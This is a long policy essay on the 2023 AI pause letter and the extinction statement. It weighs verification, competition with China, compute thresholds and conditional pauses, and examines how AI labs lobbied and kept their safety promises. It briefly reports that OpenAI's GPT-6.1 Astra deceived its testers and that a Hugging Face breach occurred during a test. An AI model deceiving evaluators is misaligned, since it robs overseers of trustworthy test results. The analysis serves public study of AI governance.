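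Nobody could provide that information in 2023. By late 2026 outsiders could see more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research AI was doing, how well people oversaw its AI agents and how it divided up its compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

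Those other developers would need reassurance during a pause, so they would have to take METR's word for it. That could work, just as a company's competitors accept its audited accounts without seeing its trade secrets. A bigger problem was that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A halt should be easier to verify than a slowdown. A training run on the scale of GPT-4 keeps thousands of chips busy for months, and an inspector with access to the data centre would be very unlikely to miss it.

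Defection would be a problem in any pause, but it was worse in the proposed one, which had no one to verify compliance and no penalties that could have deterred labs.

### China in 2023 and in 2026

Governments can fine their own companies but not foreign ones. Belrose thought a worldwide pause was highly unlikely, because every country would gain by refusing to sign an agreement, or by signing one and carrying on in secret. Countries that stayed out might even invest more in AI while they had the chance to get ahead.

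The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That was true in 2023. No Chinese company had a public model as good as GPT-4 when the letter appeared, and Chinese labs took roughly a year or more to catch up, even though OpenAI did not release a much stronger model in that time. Hinton was probably right that China would not have stopped, but that would have made little difference over six months.

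By late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the American leaders by months. Axios reported that American labs and officials feared losing the lead to China if only the United States slowed down, because Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. A six-month pause would halve a 12-month lead and erase a six-month one if the competitor continued at the same speed.

This calculation is a little too pessimistic, since followers learn from the leaders' products and published research and would have less to copy during a pause. Karnofsky also thought that an American moratorium would show other governments how seriously the United States took the danger, which might make an international agreement easier. That is possible but risky, and the stakes were much lower in 2023. The China objection is strong against a long American pause now, although it was weak against the pause the letter proposed.

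### Too short to solve alignment

Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could easily take half as long. If so, a six-month pause would provide about a sixtieth of the time needed.

The drafters mainly wanted the labs to use the pause to agree on safety rules, such as what tests to run before training a bigger model. That would not take 30 years. The objection would be decisive if they had expected researchers to solve alignment in six months.

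Six months might have been too short even for that. International agreements usually take years, and the labs had no forum in which to negotiate. The letter did say "at least" six months, which again raises Aaronson's question about when it would be safe to resume. It said that systems following the new rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody had a test for this.

Aaronson got one good answer to "why six months?" from a friend, an academic who had long been sceptical of AI doom but signed the letter. The friend's colleagues had written papers about ChatGPT's safety problems, and those papers became obsolete when GPT-4 came out a few months later. They were now writing about GPT-4 and didn't want that work to become obsolete too. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences.

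The joke has a serious point, because independent researchers can't warn people about a model if a new one replaces it before they finish studying it. They turned out to have time, because GPT-4 and its close variants remained OpenAI's best models for more than a year.

### Saving the pause for later

Others thought a pause would be more valuable later, when researchers would have more powerful systems to study and clearer evidence of danger would persuade more people to support a longer stop. Karnofsky worried that if a pause came early and nothing bad happened, people would decide that its supporters had "cried wolf". Amodei later took a similar view, that slowing down made little sense in 2023.

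The most precise version was the "surgical" pause. The leading countries would develop AI at full speed until just before it became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their lead over less careful competitors. With a two-year lead, they could spend nearly two years on safety and still be first. But nobody knows how large the lead is or how soon AI will become dangerous. If the countries overestimate their lead, they will stay stopped for too long, and if they overestimate the time left before the danger, they will stop too late.

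By waiting, a country could hold back more progress with a pause of the same length. The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI abilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. At the new rate, a six-month pause would hold back as much progress as previously took about 11 months. But America's lead over China shrank in the meantime, so waiting also left the United States less time to pause without falling behind.

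A later pause would also need preparation. If negotiators need several years to agree on inspections, they must start well before anyone can prove the danger is real, when their case is weakest. In 2026 the lab leaders who wanted to slow down still had no agreed way to do it. So although the timing objection was a fair reason not to stop training in March 2023, it was a poor reason to delay the letter's other requests.

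### Safety research on frontier models

Belrose argued mainly that alignment depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers have to build a model, see how it misbehaves, correct it and try again. A pause would leave them with models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose considered already well aligned.

Belrose cited the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued on internet forums and ran small experiments. Belrose thought this work had taught them little and had spread misleading ideas. Since then, researchers working with large models had developed practical methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

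But those researchers had no large language models, whereas researchers could have studied GPT-4 during a pause in 2023. Karnofsky thought that existing models could teach researchers a huge amount about alignment. He also thought it was dangerous to train even slightly bigger ones, because someone could steal a model and others could later make it more capable without training it from scratch. Researchers would still have had more to learn from GPT-4 after six months, but a pause of several years probably would have led to the stagnation that Belrose feared.

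Later events gave both sides some support. Researchers could not have studied the Hugging Face breach in 2023, because no system was capable of it. But Belrose had been optimistic that AI would be easy to align because developers can inspect and adjust a neural network, unlike a human brain. Belrose argued that training would almost certainly remove secret plans to harm people. OpenAI had full access to the inside of GPT-6.1 Astra and still produced a model too deceptive to release. Deceiving testers is much less serious than secretly planning to harm people, but training did not remove it.

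Belrose feared a sudden jump partly because of the hardware overhang, which is a much better argument against a ten-year pause than against a six-month one.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

Belrose also predicted that labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building a model smaller than GPT-4 that made better use of its size. The letter was especially open to this because it contained no definition, and the institute later suggested a compute threshold but gave no figure.

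Leaked details that OpenAI never confirmed later made it possible to estimate GPT-4's training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at any one time) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. With the leaked figures for GPT-4, this gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Lawmakers soon began writing figures of about this size into rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the European and American thresholds in the table. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic's proposal and also mentions California's law.

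| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Compared with the GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | About half |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (withdrawn in 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | About five times |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | About five times |
| Anthropic's proposal since June 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | About half |

These thresholds determine which developers or models have to meet extra requirements, and none of them bans anyone from training a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then basing the next steps on test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion, calling them imperfect but among the best options available.

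Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends thresholds on practical grounds, because testing every new model directly for dangerous abilities would be expensive, including for small companies. A threshold that rises slowly applies only to the few developers who can afford the tests, while a fixed one soon applies to many more. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

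A threshold for a pause is harder to get right, because it has to separate forbidden models from allowed ones, and better algorithms keep moving dangerous models to the permitted side. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency on small models by combining the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 44 times together, nearly a doubling every year.

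If that rate also held for the largest models, a lab that stayed at GPT-4's compute for six months could have gained about 40% in effective compute. By December 2026 it would have gained more than tenfold without exceeding GPT-4's compute. Yudkowsky proposed lowering the cap over time to prevent this. To keep a model's power constant while efficiency doubled every year, regulators would have to halve the limit every year, and eventually they would be regulating fairly ordinary computers.

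On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that improved algorithms had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than five times the estimated training compute for GPT-4, though these models can do far more.

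Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some powerful models and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules, IT之家 reported. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believed it trained its models more efficiently than others.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If a frontier model needs so little compute, a secret project could build one with chips that inspectors don't know about. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's most powerful models might still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Even on Nesov's view, that amount falls as methods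 improve, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI to use a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute. Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

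Loss is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

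Reinforcement learning also makes total compute a less informative measure of a model's capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the compute labs used to train models to reason had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. If this later stage continues to give more capability per operation, a model could stay well below a legal compute threshold and still have the abilities that worried lawmakers.

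Compute still matters, because researchers need it to discover better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic’s acceleration*, argues for restricting all the compute a lab uses for research instead of single training runs. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, halving a lab's research compute while its labour stays the same cuts progress by about 27%, because 0.5^0.45 is about 0.73. The exact exponents are guesses. A limit on research compute would cover the experiments that the letter left alone, but inspectors would have to know what a company was doing with all its chips. Telling research from ordinary customer use would be harder than spotting one enormous training run.

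The problem with the letter's threshold was real but easy to fix for a six-month pause. OpenAI could have disclosed GPT-4's training compute to an auditor, and a 40% gain in training efficiency over those six months would not have defeated the pause's purpose. No fixed compute threshold would be good enough for a pause lasting years.

### Pauses triggered by failed tests

Many researchers who disliked a fixed pause preferred a conditional one, in which developers stop when a model turns out to be dangerous. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out the most detailed version in September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

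1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds protections.
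5. Work resumes only when the model meets set safety thresholds.

They described four ways to organise this, which differ in how much they would change the scores in the payoff table. In the first, pausing is voluntary and public pressure is the only penalty. In the second, developers sign an agreement. In the third, one auditor tests every participating company's models, and this verification makes cheating unattractive. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses, so the government can punish a developer that doesn't pause.

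People who disagree about the risk can still support a conditional pause. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is 50 years away loses nothing by agreeing to stop if a model fails a test. Karnofsky supported company scaling policies for this reason, but insisted that regulation would also be necessary. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities.

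The word "sufficiently" is a problem because it doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be. Alaga and Schuett called the danger threshold one of the most important and difficult parts of their scheme, and left it for others to define. If the threshold is too low, labs will stop constantly and abandon the scheme, while a threshold that is too high will let a dangerous model pass. The 93% might have disagreed with each other if the survey had asked them to choose a number.

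Competition law was another obstacle, since rivals that agree to stop developing products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett thought having an independent auditor relay the warnings might help.

Their scheme also begins only when there is a model to test. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so in that case the testing itself was dangerous. OpenAI stopped training the model afterwards, but no agreement required other labs to stop work on similar models, as the third step would have.

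A conditional pause avoids an argument about whether to stop today, but it still depends on companies keeping their commitments. When a model fails a safety test, its developer faces the same prisoner's dilemma, because competitors may not stop. Anthropic adopted a conditional pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, then gave up most of it when it expected competitors to carry on.

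### Objections to any pause

The letter was at fault for not specifying a threshold or a verifier. Any pause, however, faces cheating, competition from China and the loss of new models to study, and all three problems get worse the longer the pause lasts. The researchers who wanted to save the pause for later agreed that there should be one.

Belrose went further and opposed even a pause that everyone obeyed. Belrose argued that any institution strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe. A reader objected that a pause might be a stopgap until countries agreed on international rules. Belrose answered that calling it a stopgap did not guarantee the rules would follow.

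The fear of tyranny is worth taking seriously for a permanent ban, but not for a six-month pause by a few companies. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more people, and enforcement might go as far as the air strikes Yudkowsky proposed. Readers discussing his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another reader pointed out that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. China does, so a worldwide ban would need its consent.

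## Why lab leaders signed the extinction statement and what they did next

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign the pause letter, but all three signed the extinction statement two months later. Hassabis later said he wanted to show that serious people thought the risk was real. Critics suspected that the lab leaders wanted publicity, or rules that would hurt their competitors. Over the next 15 months, most of the big AI companies opposed the strictest law proposed for them. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with either the statement or the theory that they wanted heavy regulation.

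### Reasons for signing

Hassabis gave the fullest explanation for signing in his interviews with Sebastian Mallaby. He had "thought long and hard" about it and would have liked an extra sentence about how much good AI could do. He signed anyway because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He did not claim to know how large the risk was or when it might arrive, but he said it was above zero and would be very hard to deal with.

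Hassabis signed the statement partly with Yann LeCun in mind. He agreed with LeCun that a safe way to build AI probably existed, but said nobody knew yet what it was. He also asked what would stop half the world from building AI the wrong way even if LeCun built it correctly. After the statement, anyone who cited LeCun as proof that a safety debate was unnecessary would have to explain why Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three labs had signed it. Hassabis hoped the debate would include governments.

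Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. But Altman had been warning about AI in public for years. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote in a post that a superhuman machine might wipe people out because it was pursuing some other goal. The New Yorker quoted the post in an investigation of Altman that Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*.

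OpenAI had no product to advertise in 2015, so the post is some evidence that Altman's fear was genuine. But Mowshowitz points out that even then the warnings helped OpenAI recruit researchers who wanted to work somewhere noble and would accept less pay.

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and he supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. In a blog post the week before the statement, he and two colleagues called for the leading labs to cooperate and for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes.

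Amodei seems not to have publicly explained why he signed the statement, but his general view is clearer. In a letter to California's governor, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) called catastrophic risks the most serious ones AI posed and the ones the market was least likely to handle well by itself. If he already held this view in 2023, he would have had good reason to want governments to pay attention.

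### Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face

Meta's leaders were the most noticeable absentees from the list of signatories. CIO Dive found no one from Amazon or Hugging Face on it either, though Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did sign.

LeCun's disbelief is enough to explain why he did not sign. But Meta also had a business reason to be sceptical, because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. Users had downloaded them more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). If Meta's leaders had agreed that AI might cause extinction, people would have asked them when they would stop releasing the weights.

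Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was in a similar position. Amazon's absence is harder to interpret, since nobody there may have been asked to sign.

### Refusing one document and signing the other

Hassabis took the risk of extinction from AI seriously but did not support a pause, because he thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing and a long one might make the AI race worse.

Signing the pause letter would also have committed a lab leader to much more than signing the extinction statement did. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told the Senate in May 2023 that he had signed the letter "spiritually not literally", and that he wasn't sure anyone needed to pause that particular project. Altman couldn't have signed it that way, because he ran OpenAI and people would have expected the company to stop.

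Altman proposed licensing, which is potentially a stronger measure than a six-month pause because a regulator can refuse a licence for as long as it likes. The case against the lab leaders, that they ranked AI with nuclear war and then proposed nothing as strong as the pause they had turned down, is therefore not quite right for him. But licences needed a new law, and an international agency needed a treaty. His proposals required governments to act first, and until they did, OpenAI could carry on as before, without the immediate sacrifice the pause letter had called for from the labs.

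A lab leader might answer that his company lowers the risk by taking the place of a more careless one. That holds only if the company's care lowers the risk by more than its presence raises it by making everyone hurry. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company leads the field and 8% if a careful one does. If the hurry adds three percentage points, the chance with the careful company in the lead is 11%, and that company would have done better to stay out. Nobody had measured either effect in 2023, so a lab leader who believed the statement had reason to be nervous about this argument.

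So lab leaders could refuse the pause and sign the statement without contradicting themselves. Pichai and Hassabis had said that a pause was useless unless competitors stopped too, and Altman wanted governments involved. A law that applied to every developer would have met this objection, so lab leaders who meant what they signed should have welcomed one, even if they had to give something up.

### Publicity and regulatory capture

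The Atlantic published the best-known attack on the signatories' motives three days after the statement. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, Wong (2023) called them "the merchants of artificial intelligence" and said they were warning of the power of their own products. He noted that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had just spent several weeks calling for limited regulation. Meyer had complained the day the statement came out that it made the technology seem more powerful.

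Others accused the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies being regulated. A company that wants capture will seek strict rules if they hurt its competitors more, whereas one that wants publicity will talk about danger but avoid strict rules.

In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were creating fear of extinction for that reason. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported his claim that lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Ng did not oppose all regulation, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he favoured "thoughtful" rules.

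Geoffrey Hinton replied that his leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the threat "does not fit this conspiracy theory". This defends Hinton well, since he had nothing to gain from rules that protected his former employer, but it doesn't help Altman, who still ran a company.

LeCun took Ng's side but made a milder charge. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and open models. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called the fear of extinction a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies were using to strengthen their position. Neither argument requires the scientists to be lying. But a warning can help a monopolist and still be true, so these arguments are a reason to read the proposed rules carefully and little evidence about the danger itself.

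Elon Musk replied to Ng that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", and "not some startup in a garage". A law could therefore spare small developers by applying only above a high spending threshold.

After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar, told the labs to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that Sacks asked why the labs needed the government's permission. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approvals, to discipline AI companies, and told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". When Amodei set out his plans for legislation in November, Sacks called them "regulatory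 capture", Axios reported.

Sacks is right that a lab can slow down by itself. OpenAI paused some training that August and Anthropic later delayed a training run, and neither needed permission. But competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and they cannot bind a company that refuses to join. A lab that believed its own warnings could reasonably slow down a little by itself and also ask for a law.

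Karpf's criticism is harder to answer because he grants that Amodei is sincere. He objected that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market while Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how to govern the industry. Someone with that much to gain can be honest about the danger and still misjudge which rules are needed.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The companies' actions are better evidence than their leaders' words. Less than two months after the statement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about safety and testing. More promises followed at international meetings in Britain, Germany and South Korea, and The Markup noted that these were also voluntary.

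The commitments are very weak evidence of who believed the statement. OpenAI (2024) later wrote that the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", so they can't have required the company to change much. Meta and Amazon also made the commitments, though they had not signed the statement.

A company that took the statement literally would have asked Congress to make the tests compulsory and to let someone outside the company stop a release. Altman and Amodei asked for roughly this when they testified, which counts in their favour, but a company risks little by asking Congress for rules when no bill is close to passing.

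### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Three weeks after the statement, TIME published documents about OpenAI's dealings with European officials. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) explains that the EU was drafting a law that sorted AI systems by risk. Developers of "high risk" systems would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should not be classed as high risk by default, writing, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

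OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their output could pass for human work. It asked for exemptions in education and employment, such as one for a system that drafts exam questions for a person to check. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. Developers of powerful "foundation models" faced a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category.

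This is weaker evidence against Altman than the headline suggests. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before the extinction statement, and it was about GPT-3. Someone can think GPT-3 is fairly harmless and still think its distant successors may be deadly. OpenAI also said that officials had asked for its views and that the draft law had changed a lot since then.

OpenAI's omissions are more telling. A European Commission source said that at a June 2022 meeting, OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". A company that believed the extinction statement would have objected to badly aimed rules and, in the same document, proposed strict ones for future models. OpenAI instead described its own precautions as "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

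Altman was also inconsistent about regulation in May 2023. Days after supporting AI licences in Washington, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later, less than a week before the extinction statement appeared.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, which it said might otherwise cause human extinction. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This looked like the best evidence yet that the company took the statement Altman had signed seriously, because computing power is the resource a lab can least easily spare.

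The team received far less than that. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The New Yorker's investigation, covered in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), put the team's share at 1% to 2%. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

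Part of the problem was that nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned which of these OpenAI had meant:

- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% a year for four years
- 1% or 2% a year at first, and most of the total in the fourth year

The words "secured to date" also limited the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If its total compute then tripled, that fifth would be less than 7% of the new total.

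On the third reading, OpenAI had until 2027 to keep its promise, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, within days of announcing Sutskever's departure and losing Leike. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he told the New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". He had complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him the promise had never been realistic.

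Even if it had changed its mind about which research was useful, a lab that believed the extinction statement would have published how it was counting the compute, and would have said at once if it couldn't spare the chips. OpenAI can say that it did change its approach. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing and tight feedback on real models, and they put less emphasis on theories about future ones. In 2026 Altman admitted that much of traditional AI safety work did not fit his "vibes", Tech Brew reported.

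Of everything OpenAI did in those 15 months, this is the hardest to reconcile with Altman's signature, because OpenAI had chosen the number itself and no competitor or government prevented the company from meeting it.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. GPT-4 had cost about that much, so the bill covered roughly the kind of model that the pause letter was about. The bill allowed developers to keep training these models, but according to a California State Assembly analysis of an early version, they would have had to set up a safety programme before training began and assess the model's risks, with outside auditing, before using or releasing it.

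The bill therefore avoided the main objections to the pause, because it set a threshold, had no fixed end date and applied to every large developer that did business in the state. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did around 120 current and former employees of leading labs, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024. It argued that AI raised national security questions, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill.

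A preference for federal law is reasonable, but a company that believed the statement would have asked Congress for the same duties it was rejecting in California. The three federal bills OpenAI named in its letter would have supported a government safety institute, access to research computers and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to test anything. Two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company's stance, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

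Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the bill too. The Markup quotes Google as saying the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta, whose leaders had not signed the statement, argued that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of being blamed for what others did with them.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, above all by replacing what Anthropic called "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Wiener changed the bill in August, partly in response to Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. One change removed a planned state agency for frontier models. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to the governor that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He also said he feared that Congress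 would not act in time, which in effect answered OpenAI's main argument. Congress had still not passed such a law by December 2026.

| Company | Signed the extinction statement | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, chief executive | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Scott, chief technology officer | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei, chief executive | Cautiously favourable after amendments |
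| Meta | None of its leaders | Opposed |

Anthropic came closest to doing what the statement implied, but its amendments share a serious flaw with Zuckerberg's argument from liability. They rely on deterrence, which works by penalizing a company after something has gone wrong. That may prevent a costly cyberattack, but it is no use against extinction. A lab that took the statement literally should have wanted someone to have the power to step in before any harm occurred, yet in August Amodei was still uneasy that the state's attorney general could go to court that early.

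He argued in his defence that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. He thought more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years. In June 2026, almost on that schedule, he asked for government power to block dangerous models, which makes his defence more believable than it was at the time.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a lighter California law based on transparency, and wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

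The fight over SB 1047 also counts against Ng's version of the capture charge. If OpenAI and Google had been spreading fear to cripple open-source competitors, they should have welcomed a bill that Meta said would discourage open models, but they opposed it. This isn't conclusive, because the bill would have burdened them too, and a company seeking capture would have preferred a law that hurt only its competitors. But their conduct fits Wong's complaint much better. They talked about extinction, asked for regulation in general terms and resisted it when a legislature was about to vote. An executive who sincerely feared extinction might do the same if he trusted his own company more than the state of California.

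## Lab employees: few signatures in 2023, more than a thousand in 2026

In the spring of 2023, few lab employees were willing to contradict their employers openly. About ten people at Google and Meta, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic, signed the pause letter in its first days. About sixty lab employees signed the extinction statement, but their chief executives had signed it too. Around 120 current and former lab employees later backed SB 1047, while most of their companies fought it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help develop tools that could slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet.

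### Who signed in 2023

Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an early copy of the pause letter's list, has about 1,340 entries. They include three DeepMind researchers, Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Four people elsewhere at Google and three at Meta also signed, including Christopher Reardon, Meta's head of design for responsible AI.

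*Request to AGI organizations share your views on pausing AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, counted seven signatories from DeepMind, one from OpenAI and none from Anthropic. The writer could not find a professional profile for the supposed OpenAI scientist. Pranksters were forging signatures that week, so OpenAI's true number may well have been zero.

Counts by employer also miss signatories who didn't list an employer. János Kramár listed none in 2023, and the 2026 list includes a senior research engineer at Google with the same name.

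| Company | Pause letter, early list | Extinction statement, 31 May 2023 | Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 15 | 330 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 10 | 533 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 | 38 | 191 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | 62 |

The figures for May 2023 come from an archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's list, and they are minimums. Of Google's 38 signatories, 33 were from DeepMind, including Hassabis, the chief scientist Shane Legg and the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. OpenAI's signatories included Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, the co-founder John Schulman and Jan Leike. Six of Anthropic's ten signatories were co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.

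The three DeepMind researchers on the early list of pause letter signatories also signed the extinction statement in May, this time with their chief executive. An OpenAI researcher who signed the May statement would have been agreeing with Altman, but signing the March letter would have meant publicly telling him to stop the company's main project.

### What could keep an employee silent

Hinton avoided criticising companies while he worked at Google. The LessWrong writer wondered whether a lab's lawyers had advised staff not to sign, but offered no evidence.

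In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of the obstacles in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As AI for Less Suffering summarises it, they asked the companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid people to criticise the company over risks
- a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns inside the company
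- a culture in which staff may take such criticism to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and training a dangerous model was not illegal.

Money was another reason for silence. A few weeks before the right to warn letter, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers allowed the company to cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the extinction statement while at OpenAI, had refused to sign the papers, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Six of the letter's thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

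These obstacles only partly explain why so few lab employees signed the pause letter in March 2023. Signing it revealed no secrets, so a confidentiality agreement was hardly a reason to refuse, though fear of losing a job or shares might have been. Many employees may also have agreed with their bosses that a pause was a bad idea, and a missing signature is consistent with either explanation.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

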